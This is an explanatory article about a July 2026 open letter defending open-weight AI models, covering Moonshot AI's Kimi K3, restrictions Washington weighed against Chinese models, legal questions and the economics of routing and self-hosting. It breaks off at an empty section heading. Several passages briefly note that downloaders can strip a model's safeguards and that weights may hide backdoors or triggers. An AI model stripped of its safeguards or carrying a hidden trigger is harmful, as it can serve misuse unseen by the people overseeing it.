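# The July 2026 open letter defending open-weight AI models, led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang

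## Open-weight models and the letter of 24 July 2026

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* is an open letter to US policymakers, dated 24 July 2026, defending AI models that anyone can download. Twenty-five organisations signed the first version, including the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. They asked the government to support such models and to avoid "premature restrictions" on them. Eight days before the letter, a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had announced a downloadable model that came close to the best American ones, and officials in Washington were discussing curbs on Chinese models. Much of the press credited the letter to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who shared it in his first post on X.

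### Weights, and what a copy of them allows

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that calculates with them. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the developer's software runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned and determine what it does.

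Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task, such as drafting legal documents or working in a language that the original training data barely covered. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed. Fine-tuning costs less because it starts from weights that another organisation has already paid for.

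The developer of an open-weight model puts its weights online as files that anyone can download. A closed model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or a partner, and customers send in requests and receive answers. The most capable models at a given time, open or closed, are called frontier models. In July 2026 the leading frontier models were closed.

A person who downloads a model can run it on their own computers, without sending confidential data elsewhere, and fine-tune it for any purpose. Customers of some closed models can also fine-tune them, but only through the developer's service and on its terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. Downloaders can also study the model's internals, test it for weaknesses without the developer watching, and keep using the same version for as long as they like.

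People who download an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that should stop it from helping with harmful requests. Closed models have similar safeguards, but customers who never hold the weights have a much harder time removing them. Release is also irreversible. A hosting site can take the files down, which deters casual users, but it cannot delete the copies people have already made. The developer cannot push a fix to those copies either, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix it for every customer at once.

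### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

Journalists and executives often call open-weight models open source. In software, that term has a fairly settled meaning: the author publishes the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, inspect, change and redistribute it. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and training data. Most developers of downloadable models publish neither. Without them, users can alter the finished model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what data it was trained on.

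In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), the group of seven large advanced economies, acknowledged that the meaning of both terms "remains contested" and proposed four labels. From most to least open, they are:

| Label | What the developer releases, free of charge |
|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, the code to run the model, training code and all training data, under an open-source licence |
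| Open Source AI | The same, except that a detailed description may stand in for data the developer cannot legally or technically share |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run the model, under an open-source licence |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run the model, under a licence that restricts their use |

The Open Source Initiative (2026), a non-profit that maintains a definition of open-source AI, helped to draft the scheme. The scheme's lower two labels differ only in the licence. The analyst firm RedMonk looked at 40 models that were not closed and found that half had an open-source licence.

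Everyday usage is looser. The letter defines open-weight models as ones "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure", without setting conditions on licences, training code or data. It also uses "open-weight models" and "open models" interchangeably. In this wider sense, a model can be open-weight even if its licence forbids certain uses, and the model that set off the dispute in July 2026 is an example.

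### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model to date. The company wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models, but beats the other models it had tested.

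Early outside results were, if anything, more favorable. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that in blind comparisons by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding (work on the visible part of a website or app). K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking. Axios cautioned that the model had been available for only a few hours.

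The fuller set of scores on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* supports the company's modest account of the model's performance. The table below gives four of those scores, along with the list prices per million tokens that The Decoder, a technology news site, collected. A token is a word or part of a word.

| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
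| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, relative rating) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 |
| HLE-Full (very hard exam questions, with tools) | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 |
| Price of input | $3 | $10 | $5 |
| Price of output | $15 | $50 | $30 |

Moonshot ran K3's coding tests with its own agent software and took several of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards, so a gap of a point or two means little.

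K3 cost less than the leading American models, but much more than earlier Chinese models had led people to expect. Per token, it cost less than a third as much as Claude Fable 5 and between half and three-fifths as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Per completed task, it cost only slightly less than Sol, presumably because it produced more text. The Decoder cites the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which put the average cost of a task in its test suite at $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol. Other Chinese open-weight models were far cheaper, at $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

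Few organisations own the equipment to run K3, although anyone can download it. K3 is a mixture of experts, a design that splits most of the model into many sub-networks and uses only a few at a time. For each token it uses 16 of its 896 experts, or about 104 billion parameters. This reduces the computation needed for each answer, but the whole model still has to fit in memory, and Moonshot recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. The download is 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day the files appeared. Most users of a model like K3 will rent it from a hosting company, and the open weights give them a choice of host. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through one marketplace on the day of release, most of them at Moonshot's price.

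K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This restriction would make K3 "Weights Available" under the G7's labels. Willison credited Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as it had promised. When the letter came out on the 24th, nobody outside the company could download the model under debate. Customers could use it only through Moonshot's apps and paid service, as they would a closed model.

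### Huang's interview

The news about K3 sent Nvidia and other chip stocks down and revived talk in Washington of action against Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the government was examining Chinese models for stolen American technology and might impose sanctions. A few hours later, on Tuesday 21 July, Huang gave an interview at a factory in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron builds AI equipment for Nvidia. Axios published it the next day as *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*.

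Huang took the opposite side, calling the Chinese models "excellent" and saying American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them. He said it was a misconception that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a back door, since a company can customise the model and run it in a sealed-off environment. He thought a world that relied on one model, with "one single point of attack", would be much more vulnerable than a world with many, because outsiders can inspect open models and build defences. He defended distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, as "fundamental to intelligence", though he accepted that companies should face consequences for breaking contracts or violating privacy.

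Huang also wanted the American company Anthropic to make Claude Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, available to everyone as a service. Anthropic was restricting access to it at the time. Huang thought developers should make powerful models more secure through testing and quick fixes rather than withhold them at first.

The letter three days later included several of these arguments (the single point of failure, the value of outside inspection and the defence of distillation) but not the defence of Chinese models.

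### Whose letter it was

News outlets disagreed about whose letter it was. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) called it "Jensen Huang's letter", while PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access* (2026) called it "Microsoft's open letter". Bloomberg's Michael Shepard, in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), described a coalition led by both companies.

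Headlines gave Huang more credit for the letter than he claimed. His post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reproduces, introduced "a letter @NVIDIA signed on why open models matter" and said that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, speed up innovation and enable sovereignty. Nick Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026) quotes another line: "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models." Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also shared the letter from his own account. The State of AI, a small news site, reports that he did so some hours before Huang.

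The administrative work suggests that Microsoft coordinated the letter. Both companies host the text, but the full list of signatories and the count as of 3 August are on Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft also runs the letter's contact form, and announced there that it had stopped adding names. Willison wrote in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Google and OpenAI had joined over the first weekend, while Anthropic had not.

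No drafter's name appears on either copy. The signatories are organisations, not individuals, and are listed alphabetically, with Nvidia eighteenth of the original 25. The most accurate description is a joint letter that Microsoft coordinated, Nvidia signed from the start, and Huang did more than anyone to publicise.

### What the letter argues

The letter, which Nvidia hosts as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has ten paragraphs over three pages. It begins with the 1980s, when the signatories say the prevailing belief was that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Early open-source programmers challenged that belief, and their successors' work now supports most of the internet, along with systems at the largest technology companies, in the US military and in federal agencies. The signatories write that the United States faces "a similar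 choice" with AI.

In the second paragraph, the signatories argue that American leadership should be judged by whether the country builds an open ecosystem that brings AI into every sector of the economy, rather than by whether it owns the single best model. They present open-weight models as an important part of the foundation for that ecosystem.

The letter's next three paragraphs describe benefits. The first is about access. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They can keep the most powerful models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialised ones for the rest. The second is about competition, which the signatories expect among makers of chips, applications and services as well as among model developers. They say this competition will lower costs and spread the gains.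 The third is about control. A customer with its own copy of a model avoids depending on one supplier, decides where its data go, and keeps any improvements it makes.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights on release and has difficulty tracing or reversing modified versions. They reject prohibition for two reasons. First, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Second, closed models are not safe merely because they are closed. Intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways no outsider would notice. If a society depends on a handful of such models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many more people look for flaws and repair them. The signatories word these safety claims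 more carefully than their economic ones, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test the models.

The signatories make their requests to policymakers in one paragraph. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", without defining "premature". A vaguer request concerns "strong application layers", meaning the products that companies build on top of models.

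A paragraph near the end covers distillation, and it is the only one not directly about open weights. The signatories describe distillation as a widely used way to improve and check models, in the tradition of learning from earlier technology. They grant that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns, and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address them rather than sweeping limits on the technique. Willison found this the only surprising part of the letter. Bessent's remarks that week make it less surprising, since the theft he had in mind was Chinese developers' copying of American models.

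The letter does not use the words "China" or "Chinese", or mention Moonshot, DeepSeek or Kimi. The closest it comes is a phrase about driving innovation overseas. The restrictions under discussion concerned Chinese models, but the letter defends open models in general and appeals to American leadership. A signatory could therefore support the letter and still accept a ban on Chinese models alone, or could, like Huang, oppose such a ban.

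The signatories cite no studies and almost no figures. They conclude that the government should promote open-weight models and should not restrict them now, and the argument for that conclusion comes down to six premises:

1. Open-weight models widen access to advanced AI, lower its cost, increase competition and give customers control over their data and tools.
2. American leadership in AI depends on how widely the technology spreads through the economy more than on who has the best single model, and open weights are important to that spread.
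3. Openness can make AI safer, because more people can find and repair flaws, while reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.
4. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability, and open weights help to supply them.
5. Distillation is a legitimate technique, and targeted measures can deal with unlawful extraction without restricting it.
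6. Restrictions on open models at this stage would be premature: they would weaken competition or push innovation abroad, and protections should answer to demonstrated harms.

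## The restrictions Washington was weighing

The letter's signatories opposed "premature restrictions" without naming one. Four days earlier, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) had described several that officials had considered, all aimed at Chinese models. The measures differ widely in whom they would bind, and none could delete copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

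### The options Axios described

Four of the measures dated from 2025. Axios's sources, unnamed people close to the administration, gave this account:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations with which trade in controlled US technology needs a licence.
- Commerce also circulated draft rules that would have turned its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open models.
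- The National Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director considered issuing a warning about Chinese labs.
- The White House weighed an executive order requiring any American host of a Chinese model to vouch for the model's security and accept liability for breaches.

Officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and Kimi K3 had revived the idea of a ban. Axios's sources disagreed about what the government would do. One expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban: procurement rules, threats of Entity List designation, and public pressure on US companies that use Chinese models. Another described a push to publicise possible backdoors and weak security.

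Bessent added a fifth option on 21 July when he threatened sanctions, but he also told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). By then, officials had distanced themselves from the report that they were considering a wholesale ban.

### Measures against the developer

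The Entity List is a form of export control, which restricts what crosses the border, as Cremean (2026) explains. US companies cannot ship goods, software or technology to a listed company without a licence, which the government will probably refuse, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes Treasury decides whom to add to the list.

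A listing would therefore hurt Moonshot as a buyer of American chips and software. It is much less obvious how a listing would stop an American company from downloading a file that Moonshot gives away, since nothing leaves the United States. Axios wrote that listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", but this seems to describe how cautious companies would react rather than what the rule forbids. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on imports "puzzling".

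The case of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, supports the narrower reading. Zhipu, which also does business as Z.ai, is already on the Entity List. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models anyway.

Sanctions would go further by forbidding Americans to deal with named foreign parties. The president usually imposes them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill that pointed to both this act and the Entity List as ways to penalize the copying of American models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

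If the government sanctioned Moonshot, Americans could no longer pay it or sign contracts with it. This would affect K3 more than most open models, because K3's licence requires larger hosting companies to reach an agreement with Moonshot first. American hosts could not lawfully sign one under sanctions, so the larger ones would have to stop offering the model.

It is less clear whether sanctions would cover a free copy of the weights. Government lawyers could argue that Moonshot keeps a property interest in them, so anyone running them is dealing in its property. But sanctions rules contain an exception for existing "informational materials", and the export rules exclude software that is already widely available. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats the two exceptions as parallel and traces both to First Amendment values of free access to information.

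### Measures against hosting companies

The draft supply-chain rules probably came closest to a ban. Commerce can use its Information and Communications Technology and Services programme to prohibit transactions within the United States that involve technology from foreign adversaries. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the department could use this power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China.

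The Commerce Department had set two precedents. In June 2024 it banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, reasoning that Russian law compels companies to cooperate with the intelligence services and that antivirus software has privileged access to the computers it protects. In January 2025 it banned certain technology for internet-connected cars from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

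The Kaspersky reasoning does not fully apply to downloaded weights. Antivirus software receives regular updates from its maker, but a copy of K3 can run on an American server with no connection to Moonshot. Commerce would have to show a danger in the weights themselves, such as a hidden trigger or a tendency to write insecure code. Just Security accepts that running a model on American hardware keeps data out of China, but considers this insufficient protection. It recommends that the government test Chinese models and publish the results before any ban, and warns that a ban would otherwise look arbitrary.

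The proposed executive order would have used liability to put pressure on hosts. A president generally needs a statute to bind private companies by order, and the most likely one here is the 1977 act, which is also the basis for the supply-chain programme. The order's effect would have depended on whether any host could honestly give the guarantee. Microsoft says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves customers to assess the risk.

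Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican who wants tighter limits on Chinese models, thinks such an evaluation could not prove much. He wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the weights may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. If Cotton is right, a careful host would refuse to give the guarantee, and the order would have worked as a ban.

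### Measures against business users

Procurement rules are legally the simplest option, because the government is deciding what to buy with its own money. Several departments had already banned DeepSeek's models, and since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to buy directly from companies on its list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H List). A broader restriction follows on 30 June 2027, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) notes that the listing alone does not prohibit private companies from dealing with a listed firm.

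Members of Congress wanted more restrictions. The No Adversarial AI Act, which the leaders of the House China committee introduced in 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from companies such as DeepSeek without prior approval, MeriTalk reported. Cotton asked for a ban that also covered contractors. That would have a much larger effect, since many software companies sell to the government and to private customers and might prefer to maintain one product for both.

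An official warning would not be legally binding, but it could still change what companies do, particularly those with nervous boards or government customers. Congress was already applying this kind of pressure. In April the chairmen of two House committees wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, as the first step in an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

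### A ban on publication

None of the measures in Axios's report would have forbidden anyone to publish a model, though the letter argues against "prohibiting" open weights. Washington cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing one. It could try to make American download sites remove Chinese models, or require American developers to get a licence before releasing their own.

A Biden administration rule from January 2025 restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights but exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The Trump administration does not enforce the rule and, as of June 2026, had not replaced it.

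### One company under each measure

To see the differences, suppose a US company with no government customers downloads K3, fine-tunes it on its own records, and runs the result on machines rented from a US cloud provider. Anysphere did something similar when it built a model for Cursor on an earlier Kimi model, and later acknowledged doing so, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

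| Measure | What the company could still do |
|---|---|
| Entity List designation of Moonshot | Run the model as before. It would need a licence to send Moonshot controlled software or technology, for example while fixing a fault together. |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Probably run the copy it has. It could not pay Moonshot for support or for a commercial licence. |
| Supply-chain rule against hosting | Move the model to its own machines, unless the rule also covered use. The wording would decide whether a provider that only rents out machines counts as a host. |
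| Order on guarantees and liability | Stay with its cloud provider only if the provider would vouch for a model that the customer had altered. |
| Procurement ban | Run the model as before. A government contractor might have to replace it. |
| Official warning | Run the model as before, though customers and insurers might object. |
| Ban on publication in the US | Run its private copy. It could not publish the fine-tuned version. |

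Most of these measures would let the company keep its model. Only the supply-chain rule and the liability order could force it to move or stop, and both act through the cloud provider.

Deciding when a model counts as Chinese is also difficult. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, asks in an essay for the Atlantic Council how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A rule modelled on the one for connected cars could cover anything a Chinese company had designed or developed, including every later modification. A narrower rule would be easier to evade, because a company could fine-tune the model slightly and rename it.

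### Could a ban be enforced?

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told CNBC that it is "ultimately impossible" to ban Chinese open models because their weights are freely available online, according to the interview reproduced in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. The letter's signatories concede that modified versions are difficult to trace, which supports Chan's view, since an inspector would have the same trouble as a developer. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that export controls on software and data have also "historically fared far worse" than controls on physical goods.

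A closed model can be far easier to stop than an open-weight one like K3, which nobody could switch off for everyone once Moonshot had released the weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards (Michael Aaron Cody, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

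Even that order's legal basis was uncertain. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The law firm Mayer Brown warned in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that if Commerce can treat remote use of a model as an export, its authority could extend to a wide range of cloud services.

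The reply to Chan is that a government does not need to find every copy. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". For a model as large as K3, hosting is an obvious chokepoint, because most American businesses would have to rent the model from a company that regulators can identify and fine. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls altogether but also argues that the firms providing access to models are often the best positioned to act.

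This reply is fairly convincing for large models and commercial users. It is weak for models that fit on an office computer, where there is no host to regulate, and for anyone willing to use a foreign host or break the law. A ban is therefore more likely to keep Chinese models out of mainstream American software, or protect the sales of American labs, than to keep the models away from criminals. The first two goals only require law-abiding companies to comply, while criminals have no intention of complying.

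### The First Amendment

Chan also warned that a ban could raise First Amendment issues. The amendment protects some computer code as speech, but courts would have to decide whether it also protects model weights, and legal scholars disagree about that.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

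An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be treated as "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The essay acknowledges the point is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the middle position that a chatbot's output is not really one person's message to another, but that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

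The listener's rights may matter more than the speaker's here, because Moonshot, as a foreign company, has a weak claim to American constitutional rights. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relies on the right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has upheld in many decisions and which applies regardless of the source. However, Barthold's argument concerns a model's output, and a court would have to extend it to cover the model file itself.

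Some of these measures are more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than others. The government has wide latitude over what it buys, and an official warning is the government's own speech. Entity List designation and sanctions mainly regulate trade with a company. The risk would be greatest for an order requiring American sites to stop distributing a model, or American developers to obtain a licence before publishing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle still considered it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommended building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

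### Divisions inside the administration

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI from outside government, was the best-known defender of open weights in the president's circle. On 19 July he wrote on X that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". He called on the rest of Silicon Valley to take a public position, and the letter appeared five days later. One of Axios's sources partly supported his account, saying that leading labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Axios he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open-source models.

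Axios described the officials on the other side as national security hawks but did not name them. A State Department spokesperson used similar language in public, telling CNBC that Chinese models "reflect CCP [Chinese Communist Party] ideology and values".

Trade diplomacy complicated this division. Reuters reported in June that the interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but that Commerce never published the decision. More than 100 other listings were also pending. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for the list, had avoided adding Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters's sources. Axios instead reported that officials stopped the listings to protect innovation. Both motives may have played a part. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found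 that Commerce added to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but made no additions between October 2025 and late June 2026.

In the days before the letter, senior officials settled on a public position both camps could accept: they defended open models and accused Moonshot of stealing American technology through distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and condemned the "large-scale, covert" kind. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made similar accusations, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for such theft.

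Uren (2026) concluded in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, published the same day as the letter, that the internal debate was over and that the administration "seems certain" to add Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. The officials' statements did suggest that the most likely targets were Chinese developers, not open weights in general. But Uren's confidence about the list was hard to reconcile with the fact that DeepSeek's approved listing had been awaiting publication since the year before.

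## The argument from cost, competition and customer control

Any of these restrictions would disadvantage American businesses to some extent, depending on what they gain from open weights. The letter claims three benefits: organisations can match the model to the job, suppliers have to compete with one another, and customers avoid being locked in to a single provider.

Some of the people who want restrictions accept much of this. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, both Republicans, chair the two House committees investigating the use of Chinese models. In a 31 July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, they acknowledged that such models can offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" and an alternative to a few proprietary suppliers, as Quartz (2026) reported. The disagreement is mostly about how large these benefits are and what drawbacks come with them.

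### Prices per token and per task

Closed models became cheaper in November 2026. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November at 20% less than its predecessor. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) records that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price eight days later. The table compares list prices per million tokens, using Moonshot's July price for K3.

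| Model | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $3 | $15 |

K3 costs 62.5% less per token than Fable 5.2, but only 25% less than Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most coding and office work. Other open models have a much larger price advantage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet costs several times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to the newsletter Memorandum.

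Few large customers pay the list price. OpenAI charges half as much for work submitted in batches, and takes 30% off jobs that can wait two hours and 40% off jobs that can wait eight. It charges more for very long inputs. Anthropic charges $0.20 instead of $8 per million tokens when Fable 5.2 rereads input stored on Anthropic's servers, a large saving for software agents that go over the same files many times. Anthropic also charges 10% more to process requests only in the United States.

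The price per token can also be a poor guide to the price of finished work, because some models produce far more text than others on the same task. Franzen cites FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task with its reasoning effort set to "high". Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but it averaged $12.82 per task at its maximum effort and scored almost the same.

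### Matching the model to the job

Engineers use the term routing for the division of work that the signatories recommend, between frontier models and cheaper ones. If a company sends a share *f* of its tasks to a closed model at a cost of *p* per task, and the rest to an open model at *q* per task, then:

average cost per task = *fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*

Artificial Analysis's July figures for average cost per task provide realistic values. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the closed model, *p* is $1.04. If a company sends one task in five to Sol and the rest to GLM-5.2 at $0.32 each, the average cost per task is 0.2 × $1.04 + 0.8 × $0.32, or about $0.46.

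| Open model and its cost per task | Average cost if Sol does 20% of tasks | Average cost if Sol does 50% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, $0.94 | $0.96 (8% saved) | $0.99 (5% saved) |
| GLM-5.2, $0.32 | $0.46 (55% saved) | $0.68 (35% saved) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.04 | $0.24 (77% saved) | $0.54 (48% saved) |

K3, the model that caused the alarm in Washington, saves very little here. The large savings come from weaker, much cheaper models, so they depend on how many of a company's tasks those models can do well. Even a free open model could save at most 1 − *f* of the original bill.

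Pinterest reports a ratio close to the bottom of the table. *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Bill Ready, said on an August earnings call that open-source models cost the company less than 8% of what comparable closed ones would. At that ratio, a company that still sent a fifth of its tasks to a closed model would pay about 26% of its former bill. Executives have reason to stress savings on earnings calls, and the figure depends on which closed models Pinterest considers comparable.

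The formula also somewhat overstates the savings from routing, since it assumes the company knows in advance which tasks are hard. Suppose instead that the company tries the open model first and passes its failures, a share *f*, to the closed one. The average cost is then *q* + *fp*, which is lower than the cost of using the closed model for everything only if *f* is below 1 − *q*/*p*. The company saves money with DeepSeek V4 Pro unless about 96% of attempts fail, but with K3 it loses money once roughly 10% fail. Checking the answers adds further costs, as do mistakes that nobody notices.

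A more basic objection is that routing does not require open weights. Closed developers also sell cheaper models for easier work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday tasks, and Anthropic suggests that a less expensive model can consult Fable when it gets stuck. Open weights therefore save money only where they cost less than the cheapest closed model that can do the job. They probably cost much less for simple, repetitive work such as sorting customer messages, but the evidence is much weaker for difficult programming.

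### When hosting pays

A company can pay a host by the token to use an open model, as most users of K3 do, or run the model on machines it controls. The second option costs a fixed monthly amount, *F*, for machines and staff, regardless of use. If the host charges *r* per million tokens, and extra tokens on the company's own machines cost almost nothing until those machines are full, the two options cost the same at *F*/*r* million tokens a month.

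K3 needs at least 64 accelerators by Moonshot's recommendation. Suppose each one rents for $3 an hour, which comes to about $140,000 a month, and engineers add $50,000. Suppose also that the company uses three input tokens for every output token, so that K3's list price averages $6 per million. Both dollar amounts are round assumptions, but they show the scale:

| Alternative to hosting K3 | Average list price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month |
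|---|---|---|
| Renting K3 | $6 | 32 billion tokens |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8 | 24 billion tokens |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $16 | 12 billion tokens |

The cluster would have to process about 12,000 tokens every second, day and night, to reach 32 billion. Discounts for stored input would raise the break-even volume further, since they lower the price of the alternative.

Very few companies have that much work for one model. The Chinese models Airbnb uses, described below, handle about 330,000 conversations and summaries a day. At an assumed 3,000 tokens each, that would be about 30 billion tokens a month, close to the volume at which hosting K3 would cost the same as renting it. Airbnb doesn't use K3 for this work, so the comparison only indicates how large a company has to be to reach that volume.

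Hosting companies can charge less because they pool demand. One customer's machines may sit idle at night, while a host can fill its machines with requests from elsewhere. A smaller model lowers the customer's fixed cost, but hosts also charge less for it, so using a host may still be cheaper. A hospital or bank might reasonably pay more to run a model itself in order to keep control of its records.

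Organizations that run open models themselves also need skilled staff to keep the service running, prepare data for fine-tuning, and test the model again after each change. The letter mentions universities, farms and main street businesses among the beneficiaries, and most of these would presumably get open models through a software supplier.

### How many companies use open-weight models

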